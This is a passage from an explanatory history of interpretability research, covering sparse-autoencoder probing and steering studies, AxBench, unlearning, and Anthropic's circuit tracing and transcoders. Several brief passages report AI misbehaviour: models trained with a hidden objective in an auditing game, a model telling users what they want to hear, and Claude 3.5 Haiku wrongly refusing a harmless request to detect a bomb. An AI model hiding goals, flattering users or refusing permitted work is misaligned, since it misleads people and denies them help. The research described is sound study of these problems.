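Some of the team's claims went well beyond the experiment. They predicted that SAEs and related methods were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so, and they speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in these methods. The evidence was the general shortage of successes, to which one test on one model could add only a little.

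The team did release more SAEs in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which came out on 19 December, almost nine months after the post. It covered every size of the newer Gemma 3 models, used the Matryoshka technique and included tools for the chat versions.

### Eight to eleven months

Google DeepMind's team had published four main pieces of work on SAEs in the year before the post. The delay between that work and the post depends on which piece we count from.

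| Release | Date | Delay to 26 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First progress update | 19 April 2024 | 11 months |
| Gated SAEs | April 2024 | 11 months |
| JumpReLU SAEs | July 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | just under 8 months |

The later failure doesn't contradict the main claims of the two papers on SAE design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had claimed that gated SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents, which could be true even if the latents didn't help detect harmful requests. In the Gemma Scope announcement, Lieberum and colleagues hoped that researchers would use the SAEs to tackle real problems, including jailbreaks. That hope comes closest to what the team later tested, though it wasn't a claim about what SAEs could already do.

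The team reported this eight months after releasing Gemma Scope, which is fairly quick after such a large investment. To train Gemma Scope, it had stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia. Two of its members, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had already co-written a study with Kantamneni and colleagues that reported negative results in February 2025, about seven months after the release.

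## 2025: The dispute over what the probing results show

Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent used one task and one model. In February 2025, a month before Google DeepMind's post appeared, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT and their colleagues published a study of the same question on 113 tasks. The two lead authors did the work in a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Nanda as their mentor. Sam Marks objected that experiments of this kind mainly tested something other than SAEs.

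### 113 tasks and four difficult conditions

Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token. To build each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a classifier on those. Their baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (the linear probe) and small neural networks.

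They then compared two imaginary researchers. One tries the five baselines and uses whichever scores best on a validation set. The other does the same but can also choose an SAE probe. The difference between their scores on fresh test data measures how much SAEs add.

This is a stricter standard than counting the tasks on which SAEs win. Suppose a baseline scores 0.80 on one task and 0.90 on another, while an SAE probe scores 0.84 and 0.82. The SAE probe wins one of the two tasks. But if the validation set is so small that the researcher is in effect choosing between the two methods at random, the expected average score is 0.84, which is lower than the 0.85 from using the baseline alone.

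With balanced data and up to 1,024 training examples, the second researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and got a slightly lower average score. Kantamneni and colleagues weren't surprised, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. They expected SAEs to help more when learning from raw activations was hard, so they made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
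|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Used between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalance | Made "yes" examples between 5 and 95 per cent of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Flipped up to half of the training labels | SAE probe no better on average than the linear probe |
| Shifted data | Tested eight probes on translated or otherwise altered texts | SAE probe often worse than the linear probe |

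In the last two conditions, the validation set doesn't resemble the test set, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with a linear probe. In the other two, the second researcher chose SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks, so SAEs had a chance to help. Results for the first three conditions were similar on another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

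The study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Google DeepMind's gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Better reconstruction brought little or no measurable benefit on these tasks.

### Reversing a more hopeful post

A few months earlier, Kantamneni and Engels had published a post that came to the opposite conclusion, based on a two-week research sprint covering about 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27 per cent of comparisons across datasets and amounts of training data, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 examples. When many of the labels were wrong, SAE probes won on more than 60 per cent of datasets. Kantamneni and Engels called them a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. After the larger study, they added a notice to the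 post saying that SAE probes were not a useful addition.

Part of the change came from a different way of scoring the results. The post mostly counted wins, although it also mentioned that SAE probes had both their biggest wins and their biggest losses when there was little data. In the later study, an SAE probe still scored highest on many individual datasets with wrong labels, but there was no gain on average.

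The post's strongest praise had been for using latents to find faults in datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Some labels were plainly wrong, such as the one marking "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority verdict of three language models differed from the label 25 per cent of the time.

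Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary linear probe flagged the same kind of sentence, including the one about tobacco. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the single SAE latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. It's also easier to look up a latent's description on Neuronpedia than to work out what a probe has learned.

### A gain that shrank when the baseline improved

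The researchers also wanted to know why Anthropic's classifier study had found a small advantage for SAEs. Anthropic had used a single dataset, which may have been one of the few that favour SAEs. In the researchers' own tests, SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of datasets. They couldn't check this explanation because they didn't have Anthropic's data.

Another possible reason was a weak baseline. Anthropic had taken each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, and had done the same for each entry of the raw activations. This makes sense for latents, since each is supposed to represent one thing. But a single entry of a raw activation usually has no meaning by itself, and taking the highest values mixes numbers from different tokens into a list that the model never computed.

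When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest strengths for their SAE probes and kept the last-token baseline, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training finds a direction $v$, which scores each token, and a direction $q$, which sets each token's weight. If the middle of three tokens has a score of 5 and a weight of 0.8, and the other two score 0, the weighted total is 4. The probe can therefore pick up evidence anywhere in the prompt without decomposing the activations.

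With the new baseline, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, or about five wins across at most 60 datasets. The earlier gain had come mostly from giving the SAE probe the whole prompt and the baseline only the last token.

Kantamneni and colleagues presented the study in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They had good reason to want a different result. The lead authors had publicly recommended SAE probes, and two co-authors, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, had helped build Gemma Scope, the source of the SAEs in their main tests.

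### AxBench and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had published another large comparison, *AxBench*, in January 2025. They tested how well various methods could detect a concept in a text or steer a model towards it. For each test, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, and they used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

To score each steering method, they gave the model an ordinary instruction while the method pushed it towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5.

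| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering. SAEs also did worse than the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. But SAEs steered better than linear probes, which had outperformed them at classification.

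The low detection score for SAEs reflects the latents' published descriptions as much as the latents themselves. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using labelled examples instead of its description, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection task also can't have been very demanding, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Wu and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford, used AxBench to introduce ReFT-r1, a method they had invented. Poor results for SAEs suited them, so AxBench isn't a self-reported negative result like the probing study. However, they published their data and code, and acknowledged that bad labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores.

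### Removing dangerous knowledge

The unlearning study was closer to a self-reported result. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. Conmy had helped build Gemma Scope and later co-wrote the March post.

The researchers used a standard set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. A model can get a quarter of them right by guessing, so they kept only the questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the first model.

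Changing a single latent could remove some of the model's knowledge. In one example, the researchers used a latent that fired on text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting its value to zero made no difference. When they set it to about −20 wherever it would normally have fired, the model gave a wrong answer with more than 99 per cent confidence. Its performance on unrelated questions didn't suffer until the value went below −30.

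Farrell and colleagues had to change 10 or more latents at once to remove more biology knowledge. They compared this approach with RMU, an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights. Both methods could remove a similar amount, but SAEs did more damage to the model's answers on subjects such as history and geography, while seeming to do less damage to its predictions of ordinary web text. They concluded that the side effects were "similar or larger" and that either SAEs or the way of intervening with them would have to change a lot. They reported most of the comparison as plots, so the gap is hard to quantify.

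### The strongest reply

The best evidence for SAEs came from repeating the steering test with more carefully chosen latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pointed out that a latent can detect a concept in the input without making the model produce it. When they strongly amplified a latent that fires on the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over. A latent for hair, at the right strength, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

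They measured this difference with an output score. They amplified a latent while the model processed the neutral words "In my experience," and checked whether the model became likely to output the words most closely associated with the latent's direction. This takes only one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled examples.

| SAE steering score on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
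| Reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, only latents with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, the filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1's 0.401 and came fairly close to LoRA's 0.580. But about three-quarters of the improvement at that layer appeared before Arad and colleagues applied the filter, so that part must have come from other differences in how they ran the test. If dropping a latent also drops its concept from the test, the filter also makes the test easier for the SAEs, because the published scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

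In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the published labels with user-assigned tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept the 50 latents from each site that best matched a tag and chose the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, SAEs then scored about as well as the published LoRA result, though prompting still did better. With 100 randomly chosen latents and their original labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's. The SAEs thus contained some good steering directions that couldn't be identified from the published labels, but the result doesn't show that most latents are good for steering.

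*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reported a positive result on generalisation, the subject of Google DeepMind's test. Classifiers that used SAE latents did better on out-of-distribution images than classifiers that used the models' original activations, for every model except a ResNet. The researchers speculated that training the SAEs on ImageNet, a standard image collection, had made its categories easier to learn. That benefit might not carry over to a concept like harmful intent.

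### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Marks made his objection in an exchange with Nanda on X about the March post. He expected that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents, a probe on a few of those latents might not generalise much better than a probe on the whole activation. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this hypothesis could have been true, but that the arguments for it were fairly weak and that it wasn't really about SAEs.

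A small example shows how a linear probe could generalise better than a probe on a perfect SAE. Suppose a model represents a request about weapons as (1, 1, 0), a request about fraud as (1, 0, 1) and a harmless request as (0, 0, 0). The SAE has one latent for weapons and one for fraud, and both are always accurate. If the training data contain only weapons and harmless requests, an SAE probe will use the weapons latent and give a request about fraud the same score as a harmless one. A linear probe might learn the weights (1, 1, 0). It would then score weapons at 2, fraud at 1 and harmless requests at 0, correctly ranking fraud as more harmful than a harmless request. This works because both kinds of harmful request share the first entry, which the SAE has divided between two latents.

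One could answer that a good SAE would have another latent for what weapons and fraud have in common. Nanda had also expected more of a good SAE. He had said, before Marks objected, that people originally hoped SAEs would find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break down the activations completely. His team had tested the last two hopes, and he thought a complete, crisp breakdown "should have worked better". He replied to Marks that if people are to justify SAEs by their usefulness, failing at an important task that linear probes can do counts against them. This practical argument holds whatever caused the failure, so it doesn't identify the cause.

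Kantamneni and colleagues had already accepted much of Marks's point. In February they wrote that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggested testing this on toy models whose features are known.

The objection doesn't cover all the evidence, though, and two results do count against the SAEs that the researchers tested. Google DeepMind's probe on complete SAE reconstructions, which wasn't limited to a few latents, also did worse on new data. If the SAE had captured everything, the reconstruction would have been identical to the activation and there would have been no gap in performance. A perfect SAE also wouldn't have had a "living room" latent that didn't activate on French.

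*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a cleaner test because it uses artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Marks's objection doesn't apply here because each label corresponds to exactly one true feature, so a perfect SAE would have a latent for it and score close to 1.

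Linear probes can fail too. Take the three overlapping features from the first part of this history, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose we train a probe to detect A, using inputs that contain A and B, at (0.5, 0.87), and inputs that contain B and C, at (−1, 0). An input with A and C is at (0.5, −0.87), which is equally far from both groups. It lies on the probe's boundary, the line halfway between them, so the probe can't classify it as containing A or not.

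*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studied new combinations of this kind in toy models. Linear probes failed on them, and so did SAEs, even those trained on the true features. Sparse coding, which runs a separate search on each input for the few directions that best explain it, succeeded. If real models behave the same way, the problem may be the SAE's simple encoder rather than the idea of breaking activations into sparse features.

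### SAEs or interpretability as a whole

Marks agreed that many of Nanda's reasons for pessimism were sound, but thought people were drawing the wrong conclusion from some of them. He distinguished evidence against SAEs from evidence against interpretability in general. In his view, poor reconstruction of activations and hard-to-define latents are problems with SAEs specifically. But if a method that involves no interpretability performs a task better than SAEs, then the task didn't need interpretability, and other interpretability methods become less appealing too. He counted linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers.

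By this reasoning, the main probing results count against interpretability as a way of building classifiers. That seems right, since a developer who wants to detect harmful requests can train a linear probe without understanding the model. But the gap on reconstructed activations is specific to SAEs, so the March results support both conclusions.

AxBench also supports both. Prompting beat every method that works on activations, which counts against steering through activations in general. The difference in means also works on activations, so its lead over SAEs counts only against SAEs. That lead is now the weaker of the two findings, because the SAE scores that Arad and colleagues reported on layer 31 were well above the difference in means' score, even without their filter. The unlearning result mainly concerns interpretability in general, because RMU retrains the model without explaining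 it. But Farrell and colleagues thought better SAEs might close the gap, so the result doesn't settle much.

To find the bad labels in CoLA with a linear probe, the researchers had to read the sentences the probe flagged and work out what it was responding to. Marks considered this arguably a form of interpretability, so the credit shifts from SAEs to another interpretability method.

One of Nanda's co-authors on the March post replied that SAEs were best seen as ordinary unsupervised learning, like clustering algorithms. They can give a quick first impression of what a model is doing, but they leave things out and draw boundaries in odd places. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled data will probably test it better. He thought it was still unclear whether SAEs suggested hypotheses better than techniques that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

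Marks largely agreed and said he had been treating SAEs this way himself. He conceded that many people had a much more ambitious hope, for a complete and accurate list of a model's features that could be checked for danger. He thought those people probably did have "a big update to make".

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea in *Position*. They argued that the negative results all concerned known concepts, which a researcher names in advance and wants to detect, add or remove. They thought SAEs were more useful for discovering which concepts matter, such as which features of a headline predict how many people click on it. Rajiv Movva had led the headline research, so this was partly a defence of his own work. The distinction fits the results reasonably well, and Nanda had also said that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery. But SAEs need to beat good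 baselines in discovery too, and one of Marks's own projects had just shown how strong such a baseline could be.

### Two baselines against Marks's own work

The project was Anthropic's auditing game, in which teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to have one. SAEs had seemed promising for this. In the exchange with Nanda, Marks acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning and doesn't look inside the model, had also proved a good baseline. He thought this result counted almost entirely against interpretability in general, because it showed that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised. The result is a narrower problem for SAEs than that may suggest, because semantic search only works for auditors who have access to the training data.

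The other case concerned SHIFT, a method Marks had helped to develop. He had demonstrated it on a task in which a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, gender and profession are correlated, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. With SHIFT, a person reads descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and switches off the ones related to gender. Marks considered the method important because it requires no data in which gender and profession are uncorrelated.

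Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and was now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He still believed the underlying argument, that some unwanted behaviour may be hard to isolate with data. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and a model that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on all the examples anyone can collect. The right latents might still help in that case, although deleting words wouldn't.

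Marks also thought that a fair test of SAEs should let people use their understanding to choose which latents a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of their tasks with shifted data, using a language model in place of a person. The model ranked eight latents by relevance, based on descriptions of them. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift in the data, but three tasks with automatically written descriptions are a limited test of Marks's proposal.

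A commenter asked whether the problem he described would come up if developers put as much effort into collecting data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. The biographies couldn't be used to answer this, because the simple fix had worked there.

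## 2025 to 2026: Anthropic's stated limits of circuit tracing

On 27 March 2025, the day after Google DeepMind's post, Anthropic's interpretability team published two long papers on a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Both papers discuss the method's weaknesses at length, often with a prompt on which it failed, so readers can follow what happened to each weakness afterwards.

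### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE shows which concepts an activation contains, but not how the model computes them. A layer of neurons (an MLP layer) lies between one activation and the next, and because its functions are non-linear, one latent's influence on another differs for every input.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer. It predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, using a large set of latents of which only a few are active at once. An SAE uses the same kind of latents to reconstruct its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

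Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the latents that read it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. Anthropic chose this design to address cross-layer superposition, one of the problems it had listed in 2024. If a model builds up a feature over several layers, one latent can represent the whole process.

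### Building an attribution graph

The researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Haiku, the largest with 30 million latents. They then analysed one prompt at a time:

1. **Replace the neurons.** The transcoder's predictions take the place of the MLP layers' outputs. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token then stayed the same in 50 per cent of cases. The researchers had left out easy cases, in which the original model was at least 80 per cent confident.
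2. **Correct the errors and freeze the rest.** For the chosen prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps.
3. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node adds to another.
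4. **Prune it.** An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. **Test it.** The researchers group similar latents by hand, strengthen or suppress a group in the original model, and compare the effects with the graph.

After the second step, one latent's influence on another is the first one's strength times a fixed weight. Suppose a latent for Texas receives input from a latent for Dallas, with strength 2 and weight 0.6, and from one for US states, with strength 1 and weight 0.3. An error node adds 0.5. The total is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2, so the graph explains three-quarters of the Texas latent's input, and the quarter from the error node is unexplained.

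In one of the clearest cases, Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

Some of the other tests were easier to pass than they sound. Ameisen and colleagues noted that the direct effect of one latent on another is almost certain to match the graph when attention is frozen, because both come from the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects could really prove a graph wrong. The team also usually tried interventions at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push latents to negative values because setting them to zero didn't change the answer.

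### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in their introduction that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called their published examples a biased sample of successes and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their best-known finding was that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before starting a line of verse, but they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

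Anthropic was unusually frank in giving this estimate, but another team couldn't repeat it without knowing which prompts Anthropic had tried and what it counted as satisfying. The estimate matters most for safety, because when the method finds nothing wrong with a model, a problem may still lie among the three-quarters of cases it can't explain. Lindsey and colleagues therefore wrote that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

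### Attention: a partial repair after four months

Freezing the attention patterns made the arithmetic simple, but graphs then couldn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another, which on some prompts was exactly what needed explaining. One prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", and Haiku correctly continued with "Sally". The graph showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one. Researchers had explained this behaviour years before, as induction, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method could be seen as a step backwards here. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

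On 31 July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to both prompts. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by combining a query from one with a key from the other. If each token's activation is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents:

$$s = x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (d_i^{\top} W d_j) + \text{terms for offsets and errors}$$

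Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the latents on the query and key sides, the $d$ terms are their directions, and $W$ is the head's table of weights. Suppose the query side has a "multiple-choice question" latent with strength 2, the token 1945 has a "correct answer" latent with strength 3, and the combined weight for this pair is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for 1945 and nothing to the scores for the other dates, so the head attends mostly to 1945.

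The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph. On the multiple-choice prompt, they confirmed their earlier guess that the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" latents. Moving those latents to a different option changed Haiku's answer.

Anthropic's researchers also guessed wrong about how Haiku checks the claim that a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out a banana's colour first and then compare that with the claim, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some attention heads responded when the object and the stated colour matched, and others responded when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to turn Haiku's "Yes" into a "No".

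In a transcoder graph, one latent can influence another through a huge number of routes across several layers' heads. To limit the routes, the team went back to SAEs, one for each layer's activations. The team had used transcoders so that one latent's influence on another through the neurons would be linear, and with SAEs it no longer was. It had tried two alternatives that kept the influence linear, but they accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

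Kamath and colleagues still couldn't explain how the "correct answer" latents arose, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs. They explained the attention scores but not the final attention pattern, where a token can receive high attention because the other tokens score badly. They also did not report whether the new method had raised the success rate above a quarter. The method still spread, and Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention in spring 2026.

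### Reconstruction errors and silent latents

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the neurons' output the transcoders failed to reproduce. For the largest transcoders, the normalised error was about 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent on Haiku, the model people actually used. The graphs represent this missing output as error nodes, which have no inputs, so tracing stops wherever one appears. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused.

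A month later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2025, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey reported a similar failure. They gave Haiku a prompt that spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one. Haiku refused, but its graph contained no latents specifically about making bombs. This suggested that the word "make" didn't matter, so they changed it to "detect". Haiku refused this harmless request too, and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create a bomb. They had used the graph to find a real fault in the model, but when they tried to trace the cause of the refusal, they mostly reached error nodes.

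Anthropic continued to reduce such errors in small steps. In October 2025 the team reported that it could improve training by setting a dictionary's initial directions to a mixture of real activations and random numbers. In its largest SAE, this cut the number of active latents by about 17 per cent and the reconstruction error by about 4 per cent. For a relative of the cross-layer transcoder, the reductions were only about 1 and 2.3 per cent.

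Attribution graphs also omit latents that are inactive, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. Suppose such a latent gets 1 from the default and −3 from the name Michael Jordan. The total is −2, so the latent is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph, even though Haiku answers because the latent is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented Michael Batkin, but a researcher has to suspect that a latent is being suppressed before choosing such a pair. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues still had no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects on attention.

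### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder could reproduce every output of a layer and still compute it differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues used the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for computing outputs the same way the model does. In one of two tests of this property, they removed latents one at a time over 20 prompts and compared the effects on other latents with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph's order matched the order of the effects exactly.

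In the other, harder test, Anthropic's researchers made the same change to the original model and to the corrected replacement, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations more accurately. Most of the interesting claims in the two papers are about chains of several steps, so this test is stronger evidence against the method than the correlation of 0.72 is for it.

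*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, August 2025) showed that a transcoder can learn a mechanism the original model doesn't use, even when it replaces only one layer. The layer in the example takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately, which a transcoder normally learns correctly. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, unusually common, at 5 per cent of the data. The correct solution uses three latents on this input, but a single latent that detects the whole input and produces the whole output is sparser. The transcoder learned such a latent, although the original layer has no equivalent.

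A small change to the input shows the difference. Suppose the memorising latent adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. For (1, 1, 1) it gives the right answer, (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.9, the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1) but the latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph built on this latent would show every output depending on all three inputs, when each depends on only one.

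Olah's remedy was to penalise the transcoder when its outputs respond differently from the layer's to small changes in the input. This removed the memorising latent from the toy model but left some others slightly distorted. He didn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, because superposition should blur these responses. He wrote of the switch from SAEs to transcoders in 2024: "I think we underappreciated what a radical change this was." An SAE with readable latents can describe an activation without misleading anyone about the computation, but a transcoder is meant to represent the computation itself.

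Researchers outside Anthropic found a problem specific to cross-layer transcoders. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, they trained transcoders on a small logical network whose workings they knew. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same outputs.

Anthropic's sparsity penalty helps to explain why. For each latent it is proportional to

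$$\tanh(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec}}\| \cdot a)$$

where $a$ is the latent's strength, $\|W_{\text{dec}}\|$ is the combined length of its output directions for all layers, and $c$ is a constant. If all three are 1, the penalty is 0.76. A second output direction of the same length, for a later layer, increases the combined length to 1.41 and the penalty to 0.89. A separate latent in the later layer would bring the total to 1.52. It is therefore much cheaper for an early latent to write a later layer's result directly than for a second latent to compute it.

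Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this in March 2025. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed latents for the city and the country reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into latents in the first layer. The researchers saw this mainly as a gain in simplicity, but acknowledged that the graph would be unfaithful if the model really used that chain.

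An independent replication had mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small and prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Other researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism from individual neurons. Using a transcoder, Goodfire found relevant latents with far less manual work, but the overall picture was messier. One latent affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, and an influential one favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task required. Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt, which may explain some of the mess.

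### Descriptions that don't predict effects

Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition latents by plotting each latent's activity for every pair of two-digit numbers. They found they had made numerous mistakes when they relied only on texts in which the latents fired. For example, they thought one latent was for any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected labels for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal, to be much worse.

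In the May 2026 update, three members of Anthropic's team measured a related problem. Two of Haiku's latents seemed to represent the colour green, and both fired when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent turned out to represent the codes for green on web pages.

The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, in which only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group from most to least likely to be the effective one, and scored the position of the correct latent as

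$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires most strongly | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first two rows contain the standard descriptions, and Opus did little better than chance with them. But the researchers chose latents for their similar descriptions, so the scores don't show how often the standard descriptions mislead in general. Ten groups are also too few to estimate the size of the improvement from 0.446 to 0.355 reliably.

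The downstream connections came from the March 2025 work by Ameisen and colleagues. The fixed weights between latents were hard to interpret because many large weights connect latents that never fire together. The team therefore multiplied each weight by the source's average strength when the target is active. A weight of 0.5 between latents that never fire together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.2 from a source that averages 3 becomes 0.6. They introduced this correction as an imperfect fix for the interpretation problem, and a year later it also helped with a different limitation.

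### Too much to read, and a return to SAEs

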